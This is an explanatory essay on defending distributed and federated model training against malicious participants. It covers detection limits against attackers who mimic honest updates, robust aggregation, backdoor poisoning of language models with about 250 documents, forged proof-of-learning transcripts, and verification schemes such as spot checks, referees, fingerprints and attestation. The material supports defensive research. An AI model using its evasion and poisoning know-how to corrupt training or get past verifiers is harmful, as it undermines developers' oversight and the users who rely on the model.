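Companies have begun to use protected hardware to let phones check the servers that process their data. In 2025 Google described such a system for finding new words that many people type on its Gboard keyboard. Phones encrypt their data, and a protected program releases the decryption keys only to server programs that Google has listed in a public log. Outsiders can inspect the source code of those programs. The system counts words and doesn't train a model, but the same arrangement could protect model updates. Similarly, Apple's phones send data for AI requests to its servers only if the server can prove it is running software from a public log.

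The log prevents a company from secretly giving one person's phone a different program from everyone else's. As with the chained logs described earlier, if the company rewrote the log, copies held by outsiders would expose the change. Phones will still accept a harmful program if it is in the log, so someone outside the company has to read the code and find the problem, ideally before many phones have sent their data.

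## When an attacker behaves like a normal participant

A coordinator that can read every update in full may still miss an attacker whose updates resemble everyone else's. Such an attacker does harm while keeping every quantity the monitor measures within the range of honest participants. This puts a limit on detection that better software can't remove, although the limit matters much more in some training runs than in others.

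### The argument

Four premises lead to the limit:

1. A monitor sees only what participants send and when they send it.
2. Honest participants differ, so normal behaviour covers a range of values.
3. An attacker can estimate that range.
4. Some updates within the range do harm.

No threshold catches every attacker at a tolerable false positive rate. An attacker can send a harmful update that an honest participant might also have sent, and the monitor has only the update as evidence. A threshold tight enough to exclude that update also excludes honest participants who send similar ones.

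Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and honest updates to one parameter lie between +0.05 and +0.25. An attacker whose data would produce an update of +0.20 sends +0.05 instead, which lowers the average by 0.015. Flagging updates below +0.06 would catch the attacker, but also any hospital whose data really do produce +0.05. The attacker can repeat this small change in every round.

#### Seeing more than the updates

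The coordinator could repeat some of the participants' work instead of only examining what they send, an approach the next section covers. It could also test each update on data it trusts, which can expose a harmful update even if its length and direction are normal.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) don't analyze methods that require the coordinator to have clean data, because coordinators often have none. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything at all.) In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider this requirement unrealistic, since federated learning exists to keep data away from the coordinator.

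That objection is reasonable for hospitals but weak for language models trained in open runs on public text, at least when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. In Covenant-72B, for example, the organisers could choose which text each participant trained on. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) that a coordinator with the entire dataset can overcome the problem of differing data, and they mention volunteer computing as a typical case.

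#### Making honest participants more alike

Honest updates differ partly because each participant trains on a random batch of examples. Participants can reduce this variation by using local momentum, which means sending a running average of their recent gradients. With a decay rate of 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Ruan and colleagues proved that momentum removes the lasting error caused by random batches, but not the error caused by lasting differences between participants' data.

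Differences between honest participants' data can make a robust aggregation rule less accurate even when nobody attacks. Suppose 21 honest participants each send either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The average is close to 0, but the median has to be +1 or −1, which leaves out almost half of the participants. Karimireddy and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits with no attackers. The median gave 98 per cent accuracy when all participants had similar data and 80 per cent when they didn't. Plain averaging gave 99 per cent in both cases.

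In a remedy called bucketing, the coordinator sorts participants into small random groups, averages each group's updates, and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, accuracy with the median rose from 80 to 96 per cent when participants held differing data. But one attacker contaminates a whole group's average. If 2 of 20 participants are malicious, they can affect 2 of the 10 pairs, which raises the attackers' share from 10 to 20 per cent.

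Bucketing helped less against imitation. When 5 of 25 participants sent updates that no test could distinguish from honest ones, the median reached 64 per cent accuracy without bucketing and 79 per cent with it, while plain averaging reached 93 per cent. A rule designed to resist outliers can therefore do more harm than good when the attackers' updates are not outliers.

#### What an attacker can know

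An attacker may not know what honest updates look like. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, a benchmark that includes 15 attacks. Eight of the attacks alter updates directly, and six of those rely on information from other participants, obtained by eavesdropping or by pooling what several attackers know. Attackers can't easily eavesdrop on hospitals that send encrypted updates to a coordinator. In their tests, Dao and colleagues assume that attackers know neither the honest participants' updates nor the aggregation rule.

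Keeping participants' updates secret is a weak protection, however. An attacker with ordinary data can train honestly to see what one normal update looks like, and it receives the shared model every round, as all participants do. In Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, participants could read one another's updates, so an attacker would not have needed to estimate them.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can still be caught. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against attackers that knew how it calculated its running average, and it caught all of them. They attribute this to the honest majority, which the attackers could not outweigh. But they tested only one strategy, and they acknowledge that SENTINEL may fail against others.

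### The best any detector can do

Probability theory can make the argument exact. Let P be the distribution of honest participants' scores and Q the distribution of attackers' scores. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Every detector flags some set of scores. Its false positive rate α is the probability of that set under P, and its detection rate D is the probability under Q. The two can't differ by more than the total variation distance, so

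D ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

If an attacker imitates honest participants perfectly, the distance between their score distributions is 0. Any detector that uses these scores, however sophisticated, then flags attackers no more often than honest participants.

Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution and attackers' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.1 standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two is about 0.04, so a detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate can't catch more than 9 per cent of attackers. The best possible test at that rate flags scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average, and it catches only 6 per cent. To catch 52 per cent, it would have to flag 48 per cent of honest participants.

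A longer record helps, because averaging n independent scores divides their spread by √n while the attacker's shift stays the same. The best test then catches

D = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.1 · √n)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Rounds on record | Upper limit from the inequality | Attackers that the best test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6% |
| 100 | 43% | 26% |
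| 1,000 | 94% | 94% |

The false positive rate is 5 per cent in every row, for a single test of the whole record. An operator who tests again after each round needs a stricter limit to keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, and therefore more rounds to catch the same share of attackers. If the attacker halves its shift to 0.05, the best test needs four times as many rounds.

At Covenant-72B's pace of about 21 minutes a round, 1,000 rounds take 15 days. Hospitals that complete one round a day would need nearly three years, and the attacker could do harm throughout.

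### What a long record requires

The 94 per cent depends on three conditions that real training runs often fail to meet.

#### A lasting identity

To average a participant's scores, the monitor needs a way to link them to that participant. If 1,000 phones take part once each and 10 of them are malicious, the monitor has 1,000 scores but no way to identify which 10 to average. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, it would flag about 50 honest phones and, on average, 0.6 malicious ones.

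Participants that can register again under a new name cause a similar problem. If an attacker changes its identity every 100 rounds, the best test catches 26 per cent of its identities, and the attacker loses only a registration each time. Hospitals with contracts and certificates can't easily do this. Organisers of an open run could make new identities harder to obtain or give new participants little influence. This would improve security without changing the detector, but it would also make joining harder for honest newcomers.

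#### A stable baseline

The calculation assumes that all honest participants have the same long-run average score. Suppose instead that honest hospitals' long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same size as the attacker's shift. More rounds then give a more precise estimate of each hospital's average, but they don't show whether a high average comes from its patients or from an attack. In this case, the best test catches 24 per cent of attackers after 1,000 rounds and can't catch more than 26 per cent however many rounds there are.

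The monitor can avoid this by comparing each hospital with its own past, if the hospital was honest at first and its data haven't changed since. After 1,000 honest rounds and 1,000 malicious ones, the best such test would catch 72 per cent of attackers, rather than 94 per cent, because the monitor also has to estimate the hospital's normal average.

#### A known direction

The best test checks only for high scores. If an attack might shift scores either up or down, the detection rate after 1,000 rounds falls from 94 to 89 per cent. If the monitor tracks 100 independent measurements and a shift of the same overall size could affect any combination of them, a standard test that treats all combinations alike detects less than 20 per cent of attacks.

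Operators can do better if they know which harm they fear most. If the hospitals worry mainly about missed tumours, they can test each update for that one error and ignore most other differences. They would still miss an attack they hadn't thought of.

### Whether undetected harm is small

Some researchers reply that attackers who stay within the normal range can't do much damage, so the monitor doesn't need to catch them. Dolatabadi and colleagues formalize this argument in a theorem, which assumes that fewer than half of the machines at each stage are malicious and that the detection threshold is fixed. Under these assumptions, training converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the loss has no slope, and the size of the neighbourhood is proportional to the threshold. Halving the threshold halves the possible error but increases false alarms.

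One step in the derivation is incomplete because it assumes only an upper limit on how strongly the distance measures react to tampering. This shows that sufficiently small changes escape detection, but not that every change that escapes is small. Showing the latter would require at least one measure to react by some minimum amount to large changes.

In the earlier example, the verifier accepted results whose mean absolute difference from the running average, one of SENTINEL's four measures, was at most 0.28. The honest and falsified results may lie on opposite sides of the running average, so tampering could change the values by a mean of up to 0.56 before this measure detected it. The values themselves had an average size of only 0.30. The other measures would rule out some of these changes, but an error proportional to the threshold is not necessarily small.

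#### The attacks that SENTINEL missed

In the main tests, SENTINEL never flagged four kinds of tampering with gradients. The final loss was 3.82 without an attack and between 3.89 and 3.99 with these attacks. At a loss of 3.99, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 54 equally likely tokens, compared with 46 at 3.82. The final loss varied by less than 0.01 across repeated runs with two other attacks, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

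These losses are far below the loss of 11.76 that the worst attack caused without SENTINEL, which supports the reply. In a test on a larger model, SENTINEL missed every attacker of one kind, and the loss was only about 0.01 higher than in tests where it caught them all.

Among the four missed attacks, the one that altered the fewest values raised the loss the most, so smaller changes to the signals don't always do less harm. Detection could also come too late. Against another group of gradient attacks, SENTINEL caught at least three quarters of the attackers, but took 100 to 230 steps on average to do so, and the final loss was still 3.94 to 3.97.

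These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they don't show how much damage the same attacks would do in a run many times longer.

### The error that no rule removes

When honest participants have different data, even the best way of combining their updates leaves some error. Suppose a coordinator knows that exactly one of ten hospitals is dishonest, but not which one. One hospital's data call for a parameter value of 1, and the other nine report data that call for 0. There are two possibilities:

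- The unusual hospital is an honest children's hospital, and one of the other nine is lying. The right value is then the average for the nine honest hospitals, 1/9 or about 0.11.
- The unusual hospital is the attacker, and the right value is 0.

The coordinator receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule has to produce the same value. That value will be wrong by at least 0.055 in one of the cases. More rounds don't help if the hospitals keep sending consistent messages.

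Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any training method, there are cases in which the final error is at least proportional to δζ², however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of attackers, and ζ² measures how much honest participants' gradients differ.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a more detailed limit. With f attackers among n participants, a method can guarantee a final error of at most ε only if

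f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

ε ≥ (G² / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

Here G² measures how much honest gradients differ when their average is zero, and B² measures how much these differences grow with the size of the average gradient. The number μ describes how steeply the loss rises around its lowest point. The error is the gap between the loss the method reaches and the lowest possible loss on the honest participants' data.

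The table shows the smallest error that a method could guarantee for 100 participants, in units of G²/μ:

| Attackers | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 24 | 0.058 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.094 | No guarantee possible |

An honest majority is therefore not enough for the guarantees to hold when data differ in this way. With B² = 2, they hold only if fewer than 25 per cent of participants are attackers, instead of the usual 50 per cent. Allouah and colleagues also observed breakdowns in experiments where well under half of the participants were attackers.

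Like the hospital example, their proof uses two possible sets of honest participants that the method can't tell apart. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a related proof with two training problems for which a robust rule returns the same result, so every method relying on the rule fails on at least one. Ruan and colleagues later showed that, for a broad class of robust rules, the best achievable error is within a constant factor of the unavoidable error, so better rules of this type can bring only limited improvement.

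#### When one model fits everyone

These results describe the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also identified a condition that avoids it. If a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, all honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches the best solution. The honest gradients become more alike, so an attacker who keeps pushing in a different direction stands out. In this case G is zero, and training can reach the best solution if there are few enough attackers. The team considers this condition typical of realistic settings.

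A large image model trained many times on a small dataset can plausibly fit all of its training data. This is less plausible when the data comes from hospitals that follow different guidelines, because no model can give the same scan two different labels. Large language models don't fit all their training text perfectly either. Covenant-72B, for instance, saw about 15 tokens for every parameter. But if the organisers assign each participant a random sample of the same text, the unavoidable error is small because honest participants differ little.

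### Backdoors

The argument that undetected harm is small is strongest when harm means a higher average loss, which is what SENTINEL's theorem and the lower bounds measure. It is weaker for backdoors, which barely affect that average. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats their method doesn't address, and Karimireddy and colleagues also limit their results to overall accuracy.

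Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how little poisoned data a backdoor needs. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger.

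The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so a limit on the share of bad data gives less protection as training runs grow. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for two other backdoors, one that switched the model's language and one that made it comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had instead assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that larger models, trained on more text, need more poison.

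The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A single participant in Covenant-72B processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so the documents would make up less than 4 per cent of one participant's data for one round. If the rest of that participant's data were normal, its update might differ very little from an honest one.

That comparison shows only how small the amount is. Souly and colleagues poisoned a central dataset, spreading the documents randomly throughout training, and didn't test distributed training. Covenant-72B averaged each participant's compressed update with about 16 others, which might weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor needed more examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches, and that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. None of their models had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether 250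 documents would be enough for one with 72 billion.

### How far to trust the published tests

Many papers report detectors that catch nearly every attacker, which seems to contradict the argument. Much depends on how their authors tested them. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and identified six common pitfalls:

| Pitfall | How common it is | Likely effect on the results |
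|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only MNIST, the handwritten digits | Defence looks stronger |
| Similar data for all participants | About 50% | Defence looks stronger |
| Slow training method | About 40% | Attackers have more time, so attacks look stronger |
| Few participants | Only 24% test large groups of devices | Costs and missing histories don't show |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Defence looks stronger |
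| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results for individual participants | Harm to particular participants doesn't show |

The choice of dataset can change whether a defence appears to work. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, a defence that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. When 20 per cent of participants were attackers, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on MNIST but by as much as 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

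FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its past ones, made no errors on MNIST or on pictures of clothing. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates differ more when each participant has a different person's handwriting, so malicious updates can blend in.

Tests of attacks have flaws too. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for one backdoor attack gave images values that real inputs can't have, and correcting the error made the attack much weaker. Another backdoor was tested on the same data used to plant it. A third attack's code contained a mistake in a competing defence, which made that defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. Some reports of successful attacks are therefore exaggerated.

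Benchmarks such as BackFed and FLPoison address part of the problem by testing many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually test defences against sabotage separately from defences against backdoors, so it is unclear whether one defence can handle both. But a benchmark contains a fixed list of attacks, and a real attacker can study the defence in use. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each defence against attacks designed for it.

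#### Attacks under production conditions

Another objection is that studies assume too many malicious participants. Dolatabadi and colleagues list eight papers in which 19 to 47 per cent are malicious, and defend such figures as a worst case that a secure system should survive. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that an attacker could rarely afford to control so many devices in a real system, and that poisoning is much weaker when the attacker controls only a few.

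Khan and colleagues, who also include Shejwalkar, tested this claim in their review on a language model trained with data from about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. When 20 per cent of participants were attackers, the model got much worse under plain averaging. The same attack had no effect when there were few attackers, although the paper gives the limit as 5 per cent in one place and 2 per cent in another. The team considers it impractical to compromise 20 per cent of the devices, which would be more than 60,000.

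This is a good reason to doubt that sabotage would succeed easily in a training run with hundreds of thousands of phones. But on other datasets, the 2022 study found some effect even with 0.01 per cent attackers. Both studies also concern attacks that lower overall accuracy, rather than backdoors. In the RoFL experiments described earlier, an attacker who controlled one participant in a single round could plant a backdoor when the size of its update was unlimited.

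The argument also depends on participants being numerous and hard to take over. One dishonest hospital among ten is 10 per cent of the participants. In the Stack Overflow experiment, an attacker would have needed about 17,000 devices to make up 5 per cent of the participants. In Covenant-72B, a single accepted participant supplied about 6 per cent of the average.

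## Rechecking the work itself

The coordinator can check whether an update is the result of the assigned computation by repeating some of that computation. This may catch an attacker whose updates look normal when compared with other updates.

Suppose D copies B's update and adds a little noise. The copy has a normal length, direction and loss score, but rechecking exposes it because anyone who trains the same starting model on D's assigned data gets a different update. Rechecking does not expose a hospital that runs the assigned program correctly on mislabelled scans.

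| Participant | Does the update look normal? | Is it the result of the assigned computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider who copies an update | Yes | No |
| Hospital that trains correctly on false labels | Perhaps | Yes |
| Honest children's hospital | No | Yes |
| Attacker who reverses an update | No | No |

### Doing everything twice

The simplest method is to give the same work to two machines and compare the results. This takes half the capacity, as Dolatabadi and colleagues point out, so 60 machines would do the useful work of 30. If the two results differ, the coordinator needs a third calculation to find out which is wrong.

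Two matching results can still be false if the same attacker controls both machines. If an attacker controlled 10 per cent of the machines and pairing were random, about 1 per cent of pairs would contain only the attacker's machines. The attacker could submit matching false results from those pairs without being detected.

Exact rechecking also requires every participant to follow the same training procedure. Lidin and colleagues note that participants in an open run may depart from the prescribed procedure and even improve on it, for example by processing more data. A check that accepts only the prescribed result would reject these improvements.

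### Spot checks

To save computing time, the coordinator can repeat only a random share q of the steps. If a participant cheats in k steps, the probability that the coordinator catches at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 5 per cent and k = 60, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. With a single harmful step, it is 5 per cent.

| Share of steps checked | Cheats in 1 step | Cheats in 5 steps | Cheats in 60 steps |
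|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Spot checks work well against free-riders because they have to skip many steps to save much money. Suppose each skipped step saves 1 dollar, and participants pay a deposit that they lose if the coordinator catches them. If the coordinator checks 5 per cent of steps, a deposit of more than 20 dollars makes skipping even one step unprofitable on average.

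A saboteur may be willing to lose a deposit to carry out one harmful step. Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected random sampling when they designed SENTINEL because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. If a check finds a bad update after the coordinator has added it to the model, the coordinator has to return to an earlier version and repeat the training since then. Holding back every update until it has been checked would avoid this but slow down the run.

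The participant also must not know which steps the coordinator will check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to ensure this, designed for a scientist whose training run someone else wants to verify:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments. For each one, they save the state of the model at the start, the list of data batches and the parameters at the end.
2. After each pass through the data, they combine the hashes of these records into a single hash and publish it on a ledger. They can no longer change the records without someone noticing.
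3. A random number that did not exist before, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will check.
4. The scientist keeps those segments for the verifier to repeat and deletes the rest, which limits the storage needed.

The number of checks should also stay unpredictable. If the scientist knows there will be exactly ten checks and has already seen ten, they can cheat freely for the rest of the run.

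### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

When two machines disagree about a long computation, nobody has to repeat all of it to find out which is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a procedure in which a referee with little computing power settles the dispute. Suppose two trainers each run the same 8,000 steps and report different final models:

1. Each trainer sends the referee hashes of 20 saved models, one for every 400 steps. The hashes match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
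2. The trainers repeat only those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps in which the results first diverge and send a hash for each one. This identifies the first disputed step.
3. For that step, each trainer lists its operations, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
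4. If the trainers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs that one operation. If they disagree about the inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle the matter from the model's description and the earlier hashes.

The trainers repeat a little over 5 per cent of the run. Saving more versions of the model during training would reduce this share but take more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 saved versions take up a few hundred gigabytes, and 100 take up a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

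The referee reaches the right result if at least one trainer is honest, however many are dishonest, whereas a majority vote would need more honest trainers than dishonest ones. But if every trainer is dishonest, the referee accepts a false result, and if they all report the same one, no dispute begins. The method also at least doubles the total computation, since at least two trainers have to do the work.

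### Why honest machines disagree

Verde requires honest machines to produce exactly the same numbers, because even a tiny difference changes the hash. Ordinary processors don't guarantee this. They keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a processor keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and calculate them at the same time, and different chips split them differently. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the operations differently, and these small differences can accumulate over a training run.

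One solution is to make different processors add numbers in the same order, as Arun and colleagues' library RepOps does. This limits how much the processors can do in parallel. Training a model of about 1 billion parameters with RepOps took 67 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on a smaller T4. Two trainers using A100s would therefore need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. The published version handled only 32-bit numbers and one processor per trainer, whereas each participant in Covenant-72B used at least eight processors.

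Arun and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to calculate with extra digits, round the results, and record how the first machine rounded the doubtful cases. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this record takes 18 megabytes per training step. The method slows training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and works only if the differences between machines stay within the extra digits.

The protocol in *TAO* (2025) accepts small differences instead of eliminating them. It also narrows a dispute to one operation, but the referee accepts any result within an error range for that type of operation. The ranges come from the known limits of computer arithmetic and from measurements on real machines. Trainers can keep their normal, fast software, but an attacker can choose any value within the range. This should allow much less harm than a statistical detector does, because rounding errors are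 usually far smaller than the differences between honest participants' data.

### Training transcripts

A participant can also keep records that let someone recheck its work later, without a second trainer. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this both for settling who owns a model and for checking untrusted machines in distributed training. The participant saves its model at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier loads one saved model W(t), repeats the next k steps and accepts them if

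‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ < δ

where W′ is the recalculated model, W is the participant's version, and δ is the difference that the verifier allows for rounding and similar effects. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forged record would contain unusually large jumps.

The proposal's main security claim was that forging a transcript takes at least as much work as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, whose team included several of the original researchers, showed that this was wrong. They forged transcripts for much less than the cost of training by exploiting two weaknesses:

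- **The tolerance:** The amount of numerical noise varies during training. A fixed δ that is large enough for every honest step can be loose enough to accept false ones.
- **The selection rule:** A forger who knows that the verifier checks the five largest changes can calculate five large steps honestly and invent the smaller ones.

Choosing segments at random fixes the second weakness, though the chance of catching cheating still depends on how many segments are checked. Fang and colleagues suggested addressing the first weakness with a δ that depends on the size of each step. This stopped all the attacks they knew of, but they concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

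A forged transcript can also mislead an investigation. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery leaves two incompatible accounts of which examples trained the same model. A participant suspected of planting a backdoor could present a transcript without the poisoned examples.

### Committing to data in advance

This is harder when participants have to commit to their data before training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that trainers commit at the start to their data batches and settings such as the learning rate. A hospital could do this by publishing the hash of its data manifest, as described earlier.

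Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also let the data determine the order of training. The trainer calculates

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples and r is a random number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the whole order, so a forger can't design an example to push the model in a particular direction at a particular moment. In a shared run the coordinator supplies the starting model, so participants would have to commit to their data before receiving it.

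Choi and colleagues check whether the trainer used the declared data by using the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, as does Gauntlet's assigned-data test, described earlier. Testing 1 per cent of the examples adds about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for the original training. In experiments on a small language model, the test could distinguish honest training from training that skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data in a segment.

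The test can't find data that a trainer used but didn't declare, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating an affected segment would reveal the extra data, but the verifier may not select one if the trainer added a modest amount of data to only a few segments. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't detect inserted backdoors.

### Checking text that a model generates

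Rechecking takes much less time when strangers only run a model and don't train it. This division of work is possible in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program grades them, and training makes successful answers more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Strangers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines did the training.

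A dishonest machine could save money by using a smaller model. To prevent this, each machine submitted a compact fingerprint of its calculations, using a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had developed:

1. After every 32 tokens, the machine takes the output of the model's last hidden layer and picks the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least.
2. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes. Storing the full outputs for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
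3. The verifier runs the correct model on the finished text and compares the largest values. It can process all the tokens at once, while the original machine had to produce them one after another, so checking can be up to 100 times faster.

The verifier allows for numerical differences by accepting up to 38 mismatches in the exponents of the 128 values (an exponent is the part of a number that gives its rough size). It also limits the average and median differences in the remaining digits. In tests with different processors and software, honest machines never had more than 28 exponent mismatches. Changing the instructions given to the model produced at least 67 mismatches, and using another model produced at least 125.

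Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to a model are much harder to detect. A machine can also generate the text with a smaller model, then run the correct model over it once to create a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked the probability that the correct model assigned to each token, since text from a smaller model contains too many improbable tokens. A formula based on each machine's address and the current step determined which problems it received, so that machines could not choose easy ones.

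A newer method checks the choice of tokens directly. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest machines can write different text. In *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026), the coordinator fixes the random numbers in advance. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the random numbers for these words are 0.3 and 1.1. The sums are 2.3 for "yes" and 2.6 for "no", so every machine should choose "no", which has the higher sum. Small rounding differences rarely change the choice.

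Honest machines with five types of processor chose the same token as the trainer in about 98.6 per cent of uncertain cases. Machines using a heavily compressed version of the model agreed in only about 85 per cent, below the 90 per cent required. Where the choices differ, the system trains on its own choice and doesn't pay for the stranger's. Fanucci and El Hassani used the system to train a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps with text from 161 accounts, and the model improved on all eight tests. But they don't guarantee that the system detects a forger who stays within the limits, and such a forger can still influence the text that later choices depend on.

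### Protected hardware and mathematical proofs

Hardware attestation removes the need to repeat the work. The participant's machine runs the training inside a protected environment like those described earlier, and its processor signs a statement identifying the program that ran. Rounding differences don't matter because no one compares two results. The program could also hash the data it reads and include the hash in its signed output, which would link a hospital's update to the dataset it had committed to without revealing the scans.

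The physical attacks described earlier are still a risk, and here the hospital is in the best position to attempt them because it owns the machine. Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that current systems are typically impractical for training the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes.

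Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in hardware, but they take far more computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a program takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it, and cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 125-million-parameter model. The proofs about encrypted updates discussed earlier take much less computation because they show only that an update is within a size limit, not that it came from training.

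Researchers at the May workshop reported rapid progress on proofs for running a model, and thought current methods could feasibly prove which version is running. Verifying how a model was trained was still a direction for future research.

### Correct work on poisoned data

Training done correctly on poisoned data passes every check described in this section. For example, the organisers of an open run might unknowingly include the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments in their training text. Participants who train on these documents as instructed may help to plant the backdoor, and their work will still pass a recheck.

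Rechecking still helps in such a run because the organisers choose the data. A participant can add poisoned documents only by departing from the assigned computation, which rechecking can detect, although a spot check may miss a single departure. The organisers can then concentrate on screening one central dataset.

Hospitals choose their own data, and they usually can't let others see it. Verde's referee and the verifier that Choi and colleagues describe both need access to the training data, so neither method works if the scans can't leave the hospital.

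Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Hospitals could do this only if the law and the patients' consent allowed the scans to be there. Attested hardware inside the hospital would avoid moving the scans, but it could be physically tampered with. Either arrangement could show that the hospital trained on the dataset it had declared. A radiologist would still have to look at the scans to find out whether the tumours are labelled correctly.
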